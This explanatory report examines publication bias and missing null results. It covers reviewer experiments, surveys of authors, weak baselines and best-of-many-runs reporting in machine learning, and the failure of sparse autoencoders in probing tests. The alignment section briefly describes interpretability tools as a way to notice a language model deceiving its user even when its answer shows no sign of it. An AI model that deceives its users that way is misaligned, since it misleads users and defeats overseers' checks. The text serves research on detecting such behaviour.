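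Comparing journal results with trials from outside the journals is a way to check for missing results without making assumptions about a curve. *The Power and Peril of Precise vs. Round Health Message Interventions* cites a comparison by DellaVigna and Linos in which nudges in academic journals had an average impact of 8.7%, against 1.4% for trials by organisations that run nudges professionally. The gap is consistent with strong publication bias, though the average outside the journals is still positive. However, only 7% of the studies in that comparison met the inclusion criteria that Mertens and colleagues used, so the two sets of nudges differ in more than where their results appeared.

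Researchers in related fields have since made the same argument. *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change* (Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues, 2026) adjusts for bias in studies of attempts to change behaviour without paying people.

### Other reasons for a lopsided funnel

The ecologist Jeremy Fox doubts that an asymmetrical funnel plot is good evidence of publication bias. In Dynamic Ecology's *What if publication bias isn't that?* (2026), he shows two of the most asymmetrical plots from his collection of 467 ecological meta-analyses. When he coloured the points by laboratory, much of the asymmetry seemed to come from one or two prolific groups whose effects differed from those of other groups. Fox also cites surveys in which researchers rarely give non-significance as their reason for leaving work unpublished, and concludes that we cannot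 tell from published studies what the unpublished ones found.

This could badly mislead a meta-analyst. Suppose one laboratory runs many small studies of a strong treatment, with a true effect of 0.6 and a standard error of 0.3. Other laboratories run large studies of a weaker version, with a true effect of 0.2 and a standard error of 0.1, and every study is published. Egger's line through both groups has a slope of 2, close to the figure for nudges, and predicts an effect of zero at a standard error of zero. The "corrected" effect is therefore zero, although both treatments work and no study is missing. Trim-and-fill would also add hypothetical studies with unfavorable results to balance the small ones.

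Nudge research may well show this pattern. In Statistical Modeling's *The real problem of that nudge meta-analysis*, the psychologist David Yeager says that defaults in one-off decisions often have effects of around 1, while effects in large trials of subtler nudges, such as comparing a household's energy use with its neighbours', are between 0.02 and 0.15. If large trials mostly test weak nudges, averaging only the well-powered studies will also underestimate the effect of nudges in general. Bakdash and Marusich checked part of this explanation by running Egger's test separately in each domain, and found asymmetry in all six. Differences between domains such as food and finance therefore cannot be the whole cause, but differences between types of nudge could still contribute, because each domain mixes defaults with reminders.

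Fox's objection applies equally to the fail-safe number, which requires a guess about why studies are hidden. If researchers abandoned them for lack of time, regardless of the results, the hidden studies would resemble the published ones and no number of them would overturn the finding. Selection models are less vulnerable to the objection because a sharp drop at a threshold is separate evidence, but they can be wrong in the same way as Egger's test to the extent that they rely on small studies having larger effects.

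Bunching of test statistics just above 1.96 is the sign of missing results that is hardest to explain by differences in true effects between studies. Such differences would spread the statistics smoothly across 1.96. Counts of positive papers don't depend on the shape of a funnel plot either, though a high count could partly reflect researchers testing hypotheses that were likely to be true. In the nudge studies, the abrupt stop in estimates near zero is better evidence of missing results than the slope of the funnel, and a corrected average that depends mainly on the slope deserves little trust.

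## Who holds back a null result

A meta-analyst who finds signs of missing results still doesn't know whether reviewers, editors or the authors themselves kept them out of print. Researchers have isolated the role of reviewers by showing them copies of a study that differ only in the result.

### One study, two results

For *Publication Prejudices*, Mahoney (1977) sent an invented paper to 75 reviewers for a journal of behavioural psychology, and 67 replied. The paper described an experiment on whether rewarding children for solving puzzles makes them lose interest once the rewards stop, which most behaviourists denied. Some reviewers saw data that supported the behaviourist view, while others saw the same data with two groups' labels swapped, so that rewards appeared to do harm.

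Reviewers rated identical methods an average of 4.2 on a scale from 0 to 6 when the results suited them and 2.4 when the results did not. Their average recommendation was 3.2 for welcome results and 1.8 for unwelcome ones. The paper also accidentally described dividing eight children into three equal groups, which is impossible. Ten of the 14 reviewers who were given unwelcome results noticed the mistake, compared with three of the 12 who were given welcome ones.

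An exact test gives a p-value of 0.047 for that last difference. With groups this small and p-values this close to the cutoff, the true effects are probably smaller than the ones Mahoney found. The unwelcome result was also negative rather than null, since it counted clearly against the reviewers' theory. Ambiguous data, which come closer to a null, received the lowest recommendations (0.5 and 1.4 in two versions), but those copies included a discussion section and the others did not. Reviewers who saw no results gave an average recommendation of 3.4, slightly higher than for the welcome results. That is encouraging for registered reports, where reviewers first judge a study without its results.

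Emerson and colleagues (2010) tested whether peer reviewers favor positive results over null ones. Two orthopaedics journals sent 238 reviewers a fabricated report of a well-designed trial, in a version that found a benefit or one that found no difference. Among the 210 who returned reviews, 97.3% of those who read the positive version recommended publication, compared with 80.0% of those who read the null version. If an editor accepted only papers that two independent reviewers both recommended, about 95% of the positive papers and 64% of the null ones would pass.

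The researchers had planted errors in both versions. Reviewers found an average of 0.85 errors in the null paper and 0.41 in the positive one, and they scored the identical methods lower in the null paper (7.53 against 8.24). Reviewers of the null version were right to report the errors, so much of the bias lay in how little the other reviewers checked a result they liked. The blogger Neuroskeptic describes an experiment at a psychology conference that also suggested reviewers favored positive results.

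Chopra, Haaland and colleagues (2022) surveyed economists for *The Null Result Penalty*, published in the *Economic Journal* in 2024. They invited 14,087 researchers at 200 leading institutions, and 480 took part. Each read four short descriptions of studies. In one, an $8,000 grant to students from low-income families raised the share who completed a degree by either 6.6 or 1.1 percentage points, depending on the version. The standard error was 2.9 points in both, so only the larger effect was statistically significant.

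The economists put the chance of publication 14.1 percentage points lower for null results, at about 42% instead of 57%. They rated the same study 0.37 standard deviations lower in quality and 0.33 lower in importance when its result was null. The penalty was about as large among journal editors as among PhD students. In a second experiment, PhD students and other early-career researchers judged the null results 1.27 standard deviations less precise, even though the standard errors were identical.

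Some of this penalty might be reasonable. The 95% interval for the null version of the grant study runs from about −4.6 to 6.8 points, so the result is inconclusive and does not rule out the 6.6-point effect in the other version. A journal could fairly prefer the result that settles whether the grant helps.

But the economists did not seem to be rewarding informative results. Some descriptions included an expert forecast, and the penalty for a null result grew by 6.3 points when the experts had predicted a large effect. In the grant study, the high forecast was 5.7 points, with a standard deviation of 3.2. A reader who started from that forecast and applied Bayes' rule would revise the estimate to about 3.2 after the null result and 6.2 after the significant one, so the null result would move the estimate five times as far. Frankel and Kasy's rule would make the null result the better candidate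 for publication, but the economists expected journals to treat it worse.

Only 3.4% of the invited economists responded. They were guessing at other people's decisions when they estimated the chances of publication, but they rated quality and importance by their own judgment.

It is unclear whether AI reviewers share the habit. According to *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, the company Pangram Labs flagged 21% of the 75,800 reviews at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, as entirely AI-generated. The paper hypothesizes that a model trained mostly on positive results may be poor at recognizing failure. *Prestige over merit* (2025) tested whether the authors' identity biased OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini when it reviewed high-quality papers from several sciences. Neither work varied a paper's result to see whether the reviews changed. Emerson's experiment would be easy to repeat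 on an AI reviewer, which could read both versions of hundreds of papers.

### The files of one economics journal

Brodeur, Carrell and colleagues (2023), in *Unpacking p-Hacking and Publication Bias*, studied real decisions at the *Journal of Human Resources*. They collected 20,206 test statistics from 543 papers submitted between 2013 and 2018, using both first and final drafts of the 162 accepted papers. The journal accepts about 6% of submissions.

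The statistics already bunched around the 10% and 5% significance cutoffs when the papers arrived, much as they do in published economics. Brodeur and colleagues then took the results close to a cutoff and compared the share on the significant side at each stage of review. The table gives the differences in percentage points, adjusted for the editor, the authors and the type of study, with standard errors in brackets.

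| Comparison | Near the 10% cutoff | Near the 5% cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Papers the editor rejected without review, minus papers sent to reviewers | 11.9 (4.8) | 2.2 (4.7) |
| Mildly favourable reviews, minus recommendations to reject | 3.9 (2.8) | 5.3 (3.1) |
| Strongly favourable reviews, minus recommendations to reject | 4.6 (4.3) | 8.3 (5.0) |
| First drafts of accepted papers, minus final drafts | 1.0 (3.8) | 2.7 (3.9) |
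| Accepted papers, minus all rejected papers | −1.3 (4.0) | 0.0 (3.9) |
| Rejected papers that never appeared, minus those published elsewhere | −7.2 (4.3) | 10.0 (4.5) |

Editors were more likely to reject papers with marginally significant results, perhaps because weak papers are also more likely to contain p-hacking. Reviewers tended to favor such papers, as in the experiments, but none of the four reviewer differences is significant at the 5% level. Overall, accepted and rejected papers looked alike, with a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way. About 59% of the rejected papers were later published in other journals. Those that were never published had more results that were just significant at the 5% level, whereas they would have had fewer if journals had been rejecting papers for null results.

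De Gendre and Salamanca (2025) reran the analysis for their *Reproduction Report*. Their results supported the finding about papers rejected without review and the similarity between first and final drafts. Some other results changed when they used slightly different tests or removed papers that contributed many estimates. After Brodeur and colleagues corrected for rounding, most of their formal tests no longer detected bunching in the submissions, although the overall shape of the distribution hardly changed.

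These comparisons also provide little evidence about clear nulls. For the 5% cutoff, Brodeur and colleagues used results with a z between 1.66 and 2.26. A main estimate with a z of 0.3 is left out, so journals could reject papers with such estimates more often without affecting the table. Many of the papers had also probably been reviewed at other journals before, and their authors may have changed the results in response.

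### How a penalty can leave acceptance rates equal

Reviewers could have been biased against null results despite the nearly equal acceptance rates in the later TESS survey experiments, if authors held back their weaker null papers.

Suppose there are 100 significant papers and 100 null ones, whose quality follows the same normal curve. Journals accept every paper that reviewers rate above a fixed standard, and 80 of the significant papers meet it. If reviewers rate null papers 0.37 standard deviations too low, as the economists in Chopra's study did, only 68 of the null papers meet it. But authors who expect this may hold back their 15 weakest null papers. Journals then accept 68 of the 85 null papers they receive, which is also 80%, even though the penalty has kept out 12 papers that would otherwise have been accepted.

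Researchers in the TESS experiments held back 20 of their 46 null results. If these were mainly the weak ones, which they may not have been, that would be more than enough to hide a penalty of this size. Brodeur and colleagues also surveyed 143 economists and found some imprecise evidence that those with more publications were more likely to abandon or withhold a study after a null result. If the best researchers submit the fewest null results, the null papers that journals receive are weaker than average, and equal acceptance rates would suggest reviewers are lenient towards them.

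The penalty for a null result can also be a delay or a less prominent journal. A physicist quoted in *Challenges in publishing null results in a journal*, part of a survey by the publisher Springer Nature, said that three journals rejected a null paper before a fourth accepted it, whereas the group's positive results typically needed one submission. Other researchers missed the paper as a result and kept describing the disproved idea as untested. A study that checked only whether papers were eventually published would not detect this penalty.

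### What authors say

In the survey by Brodeur and colleagues, 30% of the economists had stopped a study after a null result within the past five years, and 27% had decided not to submit a paper. On average, they rated the importance of statistical significance to editors and reviewers at 8 out of 10. Economists were 8 percentage points more likely to have stopped or withheld a study for each extra point they gave on that scale. This is consistent with authors giving up because they expect rejection, though some may have adopted that belief afterwards to justify giving up.

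Springer Nature's survey covered 11,069 researchers in all disciplines. It counted any outcome that failed to confirm the desired hypothesis as null, so its figures also include negative and inconclusive results. According to *Current practices in sharing null results*, 53% had taken part in a project with mostly or only null results. Of those who had obtained null results, 68% had shared them in some way, often in conversation or at a conference, but only 30% had submitted a paper based on them. (The survey bases these last two figures on 7,057 people, which is hard to reconcile with 53% of the sample, or about 5,900.)

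Of the 2,119 researchers who had submitted a paper on null results, 58% said that a journal had accepted their most recent one. So out of every 100 researchers with null results, about 70 had never submitted a paper on them, 13 had failed to get their latest one accepted or could not remember, and 17 had succeeded. Most of the loss comes before submission. The survey has no matching figures for positive results, so we cannot tell from it how much of that loss is due to the results being null. The respondents also came from Springer Nature's audience, and people who care about null results may have been more likely to answer.

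The survey asked 1,489 researchers what worried them about publishing null results in a journal. These researchers thought sharing null results was important but had never tried it. The most common worry was rejection (69%), followed by not knowing where to submit (52%). Only 20% said it would take too much time.

Surveys about particular abandoned projects give a different ranking. In his post on Dynamic Ecology, Jeremy Fox describes a 2003 study in which Julia Koricheva asked people who had written Finnish and Swedish ecology theses why some of their chapters had never been published. They mostly said they had lacked time or moved on to other topics, and hardly ever mentioned a lack of significance. When journals had rejected a chapter, it was usually for faults in design, analysis or writing, for a lack of novelty, or for a poor fit with the journal.

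Fox also describes a 2026 survey of experimentalists, published in the journal *Synthese*. Most of their abandoned projects had ended during early data analysis, mainly for lack of time. Other common reasons were that the results seemed uninteresting or that the story needed more experiments. Lack of significance was never the reason a submitted project went unpublished.

The rankings probably differ because the studies asked different questions. Springer Nature asked people what worried them about publishing null results, and rejection is an obvious answer. It also asked only people who already considered these results important, which left out anyone who had dropped a null result because it seemed pointless. Koricheva and the *Synthese* team asked about decisions researchers had made. The answers to that question are better evidence of why projects end, provided that researchers know their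 own reasons.

### When it pays to drop a publishable null

Lack of time is an incomplete explanation, because authors choose how to spend the time they have. Suppose an author has three free months and two finished studies, one significant and one null, and either would take all three months to write up. Each has an 80% chance of acceptance, but the significant one would appear in a better journal and attract more citations, so the author values it at 2 units of credit and the null at 1. The expected credit is:

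significant result: 0.8 × 2 = 1.6

null result: 0.8 × 1 = 0.8

The author writes up the significant study. Even guaranteed acceptance would raise the null paper's value only to 1, which is still less than the significant paper's value, so the author would make the same choice. If another significant result is ready three months later, the author puts off the null paper again. If asked why it was never published, the author can truthfully say there wasn't time, and would be right to think that a journal would have accepted it.

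The factor of two is invented, but if both papers take equally long to write and are equally likely to be accepted, any advantage for the significant one leads to the same choice. There is some evidence of such an advantage in ecology. Martínez–Abraín's *Why do ecologists aim to get positive results?* cites a study by Leimu and Koricheva in which papers that supported their hypothesis were cited more often. It also cites Koricheva's 2003 study as evidence that non-significant results are hard to publish in high-impact journals. So the thesis chapters with null results may have been published about as often as the others but earned their authors less credit.

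Shortening null papers would do more to change this choice than making journals more willing to publish them. The significant study yields about 0.53 units per month of writing, so a null paper worth 0.8 units is a better use of time if the author can finish it in less than a month and a half.

Researchers have reasons besides writing time to hold back a null result. Hoces de la Guardia and colleagues offered economists free help, but the offer brought in no extra results. Publishing a null result can also make enemies. One physicist in Springer Nature's survey had shown that a famous group's method was unreliable in some cases, and reported losing a grant over the paper, which is now well cited. About 20% of the 1,228 respondents who had published null results reported some negative consequence, including feeling like a failure.

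### Is "uninteresting" another word for null?

The experimentalists in the *Synthese* survey treated uninteresting results and non-significant results as separate reasons for stopping. A result can be one without being the other, since a significant effect may be too small or too obvious to interest anyone, and a precise null result on a disputed treatment may interest many people.

Chopra's experiment shows that they also overlap. Economists rated the importance of the same study 0.33 standard deviations lower when its result was null. Suppose authors judge their own work the same way and abandon any project below a fixed level of importance. If this standard removes 30% of projects with significant results, and importance is normally distributed, it removes about 42% of those with null results. Every author who stopped could honestly answer "uninteresting", yet of every 42 null projects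 abandoned, about 12 would have survived if the result had been significant.

Another way to test a stated reason for not publishing is to check whether it stops null and significant projects equally often. In the theses Koricheva studied, non-significant results were no more common in unpublished chapters than in published ones, so lack of time seems to have been a separate reason there. In the earlier TESS experiments, some researchers also blamed other work, but a general shortage of time could not have left so many null results and so few strong ones unwritten.

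Fox does not say how many of the "uninteresting" projects in the *Synthese* survey had null results, so the answers could fit either pattern. A better survey would ask researchers to rate the importance of their question before and after they see the data. If the ratings drop mainly when the result is null, "uninteresting" is largely a judgement about the result.

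## Negative results in machine learning

Researchers in medicine and psychology usually claim that an effect exists, while those in machine learning usually claim that a new method beats a baseline (an existing or simple method) on a benchmark (a test that many teams share). *Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* (Karl, Kemeter and colleagues, 2024), a position paper from the ICML conference, expresses this claim as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the new method performs no better than existing ones on a relevant set of problems. A negative result is a failure to reject that hypothesis, even if the results are too noisy to settle the question.

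Many machine learning papers compare two scores and call the higher one better, without running a significance test. *Reproducibility* (Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams, 2025) notes that many venues set no rules on sample size and that many papers don't report one. Without a test, it is much easier for a useless idea to look successful. Suppose a new method is exactly as good as the baseline, whose published score equals its true average. A significance test would find an improvement 2.5% of the time, but a single run of the new method would score higher half the time.

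Researchers may develop a method that doesn't work, then drop it without telling anyone. A replication can fail when another team runs a published method and cannot reach the published score. A new method can also score as well as reported but lose its advantage once someone properly tunes the old method it was compared with. In this last case, the supposed gain was published as a positive result rather than left in a file drawer.

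Some researchers report that weak baselines inflated gains in their own work. *When Tabular Foundation Models Transfer Across Modalities* (2026) describes an earlier analysis with gains of about 41 percentage points on three audio datasets. After the team tuned the baseline, the gains on two of them fell to 18 or 19 points. *AutoTuneBench* (2026) reports a piece of code that ran 10.6 times faster than a naive starting version but only 2.03 times faster than a fair baseline.

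### The best of 20 runs

Suppose two methods are equally good, and their scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of one point because each run starts from different random numbers. A team runs the old method once and the new one 20 times, then reports the best of the 20. If the scores are normally distributed, the new method will appear better by about 1.9 points on average.

Suppose a new method is no better than an old one, but researchers compare the best of 20 runs of the new method with a single run of the old one. The new method will nearly always win. Each of the 21 runs is equally likely to score highest, so the old method wins, on average, only once in 21 comparisons.

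| Runs of the new method | Expected gain of the best run over one old run | Chance that the new method looks better |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 5 | 1.2 points | 83% |
| 20 | 1.9 points | 95% |
| 100 | 2.5 points | 99% |

Running both methods 20 times and comparing the averages removes the bias and leaves a standard error of about 0.3 points. Comparing the best of each method's 20 runs also gives an expected gain of zero, although both scores are then too high. This may help explain a result in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026). Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert chose hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) by test score, which textbooks forbid. This inflated the scores, but often only slightly, and it hardly changed the ranking of the models. Giving one method more tries than the other is a greater danger.

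If the 20 runs differ only in their random seeds, the gain will disappear when somebody repeats the winning run with a new seed. If they differ in their hyperparameters, part of the gain may last, but it comes from the tuning, and the old method might have improved just as much with the same amount of tuning.

A field can produce the same illusion even if no team runs a method more than once. Suppose 20 teams each try a different new method, all exactly as good as the old one, and publish only if they beat the best score so far. On average, two or three teams will publish, the record will rise by about 1.9 points, and about 17 failures will go unreported.

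A baseline that is low by chance can also make a method look better than it is. *Layerwise Learning-Rate Scaling in Vision Networks* (2026) compares baseline accuracies stored in a collection of models with those of freshly trained copies. For the four cases the search had selected, the stored accuracies were 12.8 points too low, and an apparent gain of 9.0 points became a loss of 3.9. For 13 unselected cases, the discrepancy was only 1.4 points. The stored baseline tended to be further off when the apparent gain was larger, so a search for large gains will tend to select bad baselines.

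### Machine learning for fluid equations

The most detailed study of weak baselines comes from physics. Partial differential equations describe how quantities such as pressure and velocity change over space and time. Computers usually solve them approximately with standard numerical methods, but many researchers have tried to solve them faster with neural networks. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, searched for every article comparing the speed of the two approaches on fluid-related equations. Of the 82 they found, 76 (93%) claimed that machine learning was faster, four claimed that it was slower, and two reported similar or varied performance.

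McGreivy and Hakim then checked whether each winning comparison was fair. A standard solver can run faster if it is allowed to be less accurate, so a fair test compares the methods at equal accuracy or equal running time. It also uses an efficient numerical method for the equation in question. Sixty of the 76 articles (79%) broke at least one of these rules, 14 appeared to follow both, and two were doubtful. Gains tended to be smaller in the fair comparisons. McGreivy and Hakim emailed every article's authors and received 15 replies, six of which disagreed with their judgement. They changed six ratings in response to the replies.

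They also reran ten of the weak comparisons with stronger baselines, and in seven of them the standard method did better. The Fourier neural operator, a widely cited method, had seemed up to 1,000 times faster than a standard solver because the solver was producing a more accurate answer. At equal accuracy, the neural operator was seven times faster. DeepONet, another well-known method, went from 24 times faster than the standard method to 10 times slower.

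If those ten were typical of all 60 articles with weak baselines, about 42 claimed wins would become losses, and machine learning would win in about 41% of the 82 articles. This is only an illustration, because McGreivy and Hakim mostly chose highly cited articles about simple problems. But it shows that weak baselines could hide many negative results even if every study were published.

The 93% figure can't show how often machine learning loses across all the studies researchers ran, because the review included only articles that compared speeds. A team whose network turned out to be slow could publish its accuracy without the timing and so be left out of the count. A weak baseline also doesn't prove that researchers chose it to get a good result. McGreivy and Hakim partly blame a lack of expertise in numerical methods among machine learning researchers. But that is a poor explanation for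 three of the articles, which used a weaker baseline in the abstract than in the results or appendix.

For more direct evidence of selective reporting, they examined articles on physics-informed neural networks, which are known to be slower than standard solvers at this kind of problem. Only five of the 60 articles (8%) compared the networks' speed with a standard solver's in the abstract. Of the 76 articles that claimed to beat a standard solver, 61 (80%) compared speeds in the abstract.

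This contrast is weaker than it looks, because the 76 articles had to report speed to be in the sample. Only seven of the 60 articles on physics-informed networks reported speed anywhere, and five of those seven put it in the abstract, close to the rate among articles in which machine learning was faster. The other 53 provide stronger evidence of bias, because they left out a comparison their authors must have known was unfavourable, though some may have thought it too familiar to mention. McGreivy and Hakim say they have evidence of reporting bias but not proof.

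### Weak baselines elsewhere

*A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (Ritzert, 2026) used a language model to extract 27,723 results from 885 papers on machine learning for graphs such as molecules and citation networks. In 67.1% of the papers, at least one result was significantly worse than a value another paper had already reported for the same method.

That figure may overstate how widespread the problem is. The papers contain about 31 results each, so if the results were independent, an error rate of only 3.5% per result would produce it. The best published value for a popular method is also the highest of many, so it is partly due to luck, as in the best-of-20 example. When neither paper gave a standard deviation, Ritzert counted any difference as significant.

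The size of the gaps is more worrying. In 38.5% of cases, replacing a paper's figure for a method with the best published figure for that method would close at least half the distance to the best known result. In 57.3% of the papers that use the Cornell dataset, the best known result from a simple network that ignores the dataset's links beats every more elaborate method.

Similar problems have appeared in newer areas. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes how Chandak and colleagues checked seven papers claiming that reinforcement learning (training by reward) improved the reasoning of language models. They did not find the improvements, because the papers had greatly understated the models' scores before training. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) found that tuning published baselines can change which method ranks first.

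### Whether to publish failures

Karl and colleagues argue that the field should publish more failures, though they don't want them to make up most papers. Their main argument is that when nobody reports a failed idea, other teams waste time and computing power trying it again. They also think that rewarding higher scores pushes researchers towards safe projects, since an original idea gets little credit if it doesn't beat the baseline. They acknowledge that some of their own papers have been rejected for uncompetitive results.

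Papers showing that an established method fails are more likely to be published than papers showing that a new one does, and some have been very useful. A 1994 paper on why recurrent networks are hard to train led to a design that avoided the problem. Karl and colleagues suggest that reviewers first judge a version of each paper without its results, much as they do for registered reports. So far, machine learning researchers have tried such ideas mainly in workshops. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams mention preregistration workshops at the NeurIPS conference in 2020 and 2021, which drew few submissions compared with the main conference.

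One objection to publishing negative results is that an idea may have failed only because the researchers chose bad hyperparameters, tested it on the wrong problem or made a programming mistake. Karl and colleagues reply that a success can be just as misleading if it depends on lucky settings or hand-picked datasets, and that reviewers should demand careful experiments in both cases.

A single failed run is usually weaker evidence about a machine learning method than a single success, because it leaves many other settings untried. Suppose a good idea succeeds on a quick attempt 40% of the time, and a bad idea appears to succeed 5% of the time. A success is then eight times as likely if the idea is good (40% against 5%), but a failure is only about 1.6 times as likely if the idea is bad (95% against 60%). Now suppose the team tunes the method thoroughly and confirms the result on fresh data,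 so that a good idea fails only 10% of the time, while a bad idea still appears to succeed 5% of the time. A failure is then 9.5 times as likely if the idea is bad. A report of a failure is therefore much more informative when it describes how thoroughly the team tuned and tested the method.

There is some evidence that implementation affects results less when a change is small and precise. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had two AI models separately implement the same 66 ideas, and in 58 cases the results differed by no more than a quarter of a standard deviation. The exceptions included cases with vague instructions and a run that stopped before training had finished. However, these were single changes to small programs, and a completely new method leaves far more to the person who implements it.

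*LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* proposes sorting failures into three groups: those caused by poor methods, those where a sound experiment contradicted the idea, and those where nobody can tell which happened. It warns that publishing many careless reports could be worse than publishing none, and that a preliminary computer experiment may fail only because of its implementation. Under this scheme, a quick failed attempt with little tuning would usually belong in the unclear group. Nobody has tested whether people can apply the categories consistently.

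### AI systems that learn from a filtered literature

AI systems now propose and run experiments, and they learn much of their science from published papers. The same paper argues that a model trained mostly on reports of success will overestimate how often ideas work. Chauhan (2026) fears in *Dead Science Walking* that automation will make this worse, because an AI system may retrieve mostly positive papers, summarise them too confidently and then reward its own confident conclusions. One example is ego depletion, the theory that self-control runs out with use. A large replication found little support for it, but a system that retrieved only the earlier papers could propose it again as a promising idea.

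Chauhan measures the distortion with a "null result gap":

gap = share of published hypotheses presented as successful − share that are true or replicate

Chauhan puts the share of psychology studies presented as successful at 92% and the share that replicate at 36%, a gap of 56 percentage points. The replication figure comes from a project that repeated 100 studies. Rougher estimates of the gap are 60 points for drug discovery and 35 for cancer biology. Chauhan says all three gaps are reliable only as orders of magnitude.

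The psychology estimate uses a failed replication as a sign that the original claim was false. But van Zwet and colleagues' estimates showed that a result can easily fail to replicate even when its direction is right, so the true gap could be much smaller.

Despite its name, the gap measures how far a literature overstates its success, rather than how many null results are missing. Hidden null results are only one possible cause of overstatement. If a field's tests were never wrong but its journals published no null results, all its published hypotheses would look successful and be true, so the gap would be zero. If a field published every result but p-hacked heavily, the gap could be large.

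Chauhan also estimates how much an AI system would amplify the gap, multiplying assumed factors of 1.4 for retrieval, 1.3 for writing and 1.2 for evaluation to get about 2.2. Other studies of bias inspired these numbers, but nobody measured them in a working AI scientist. Each factor is defined as at least 1, so the calculation could never show a system reducing the bias.

Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, used GPT-4 to simulate the participants in 70 survey experiments. Its predictions closely tracked the real effects, even for studies that were not public when its training data ended, but they were systematically too large. This could be because the model learned from inflated published effects, or because its simulated participants reacted more uniformly than real people do.

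Bansal and colleagues asked five leading models to predict how 269 proposed changes would affect small programs' scores, and found no general tendency towards optimism. They conclude that the models underestimate large changes, but any imperfect forecaster appears to do so when the changes are sorted by their actual size. Sorting them by predicted size reverses the conclusion. The published figures imply that the actual changes were, on average, about 80% as large as the best model predicted and 60% to 70% as large as the others predicted.

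The models therefore seem to overestimate both improvements and damage, whereas a literature without failures should mainly make them overestimate improvements. However, they could still be too optimistic about ordinary research proposals. In this test, the researchers had requested half of the ideas in the hope that they would worsen the scores, and their instructions to the models included a reminder that changes sometimes do harm.

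A model's later training can also change how it judges probabilities. In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) asked models for the chance that something would succeed and, separately, the chance that it would fail. They call a model optimistic if the two answers add up to more than 100%, which is an odd measure because overrating failure raises the total as much as overrating success. But when developers turned basic text predictors into chat assistants, the total fell by 6 to 16 points in one family of models and rose by 15 to 41 in another. A skewed forecast therefore doesn't by itself show that a model picked up its bias from the scientific literature.

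Records of past experiments can considerably improve forecasts of new ones. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, gave a language model the results of earlier experiments from the same project and asked it to rank new ones. The average correlation between its ranking and the true one rose from 0.51 to 0.77 across five projects. Records from other projects helped less, and they can mislead. For example, a change that had usually helped elsewhere made one model worse because that model already used a version of it.

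Wang and colleagues recommend keeping records of experiments that brought no improvement. They did not compare forecasts made with and without these records, so their work does not show how much the records contributed. There is some evidence from chemistry that including failures helps. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* reports that a language model predicted reactions more accurately after its developers added failed reactions to its training data.

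## Reported failures of alignment methods

Alignment research aims to make AI systems act as their developers intend, and to detect when they do not. The field has no equivalent of the FDA's files, so nobody can list the methods that researchers tried and dropped without publishing the results. Some failures became public, and later papers and posts record how other researchers responded. The fullest record concerns sparse autoencoders (SAEs), a tool for reading a language model's internal activity.

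### What sparse autoencoders were meant to do

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers called activations. If researchers could read them, they might notice that a model was deceiving its user even when its written answer gave no sign of it. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) argued that individual neurons, which each produce one of these numbers, are the wrong unit to study because many respond to a mixture of seemingly unrelated things. One neuron in an image-recognition model, for example, responded to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network that needs to represent more concepts than it has neurons spreads each concept over many neurons, so each neuron helps represent many concepts.

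An SAE is a second network that tries to undo this mixing. It converts the activations into a much longer list of "features", most of which are zero for any given text, and then rebuilds the original activations from that list. Its training minimises

loss = (error in the rebuilt activations)² + λ × (penalty for active features)

The first term penalises lost information, the second favours explanations that use few features, and λ sets the balance between them. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept, which researchers can name by looking at the texts that activate it. Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, thinks many people saw SAEs as a step towards "enumerative safety", which would need an exhaustive and accurate account of what a model computes.

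Researchers don't know the true set of concepts inside a language model, so they mostly judged sparse autoencoders (SAEs) by how well the SAEs rebuilt the model's activations with a given number of features. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, warned that the usual way of reporting these results made the loss in performance look small. When researchers replaced one layer's activations with the SAE's version, the model typically predicted text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

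A more direct check is whether SAEs help with a practical task. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) noted that there were "surprisingly few negative results" of this kind and named two. It also listed only three successes, each a detailed study of a single example, so a simpler explanation than unpublished failures is that hardly anyone had run the test.

### SAEs on 113 datasets

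Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAEs on probing. A linear probe uses a weighted sum of a model's activations to sort texts into two classes, such as front-page headlines and other headlines. An SAE probe does the same with a small number of SAE features (16 or 128 in the main tests), those whose average values differ most between the classes.

An SAE loses some information, so the team expected its probes to do worse when training data were plentiful. They hoped the SAE probes would have an advantage in harder conditions, because a probe limited to meaningful features should have fewer ways to fit accidental patterns. They collected 113 datasets and tested four such conditions: very few training examples, very unequal classes, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data. The baselines were logistic regression (an ordinary linear probe) and four other standard classifiers, each tried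 with ten settings.

For the first two conditions, the team simulated a researcher choosing between methods. They picked the baseline that scored best on a validation set, recorded its score on separate test data, then repeated the process with SAE probes among the candidates. With plentiful data, an SAE probe was selected on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. In the harder conditions, SAE probes were selected on up to 40 datasets but did not meaningfully raise the average score. Wrong labels and unfamiliar test data make a validation set unreliable, so in those conditions the team compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression, and the SAE probe again did no better.

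The project described in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* could easily have produced a positive paper. Its two lead authors, Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels, write that promising results repeatedly misled them until they built a stronger baseline. When they let SAE probes use every word of a text instead of only the last, the share of datasets on which SAEs outperformed the baseline rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% once they let the baseline use every word too. An apparent advantage on badly labelled data disappeared when they stopped choosing the best method by its test score. They had wanted SAEs to perform well, and they describe the final results as substantially more negative than those they had posted a few months earlier.

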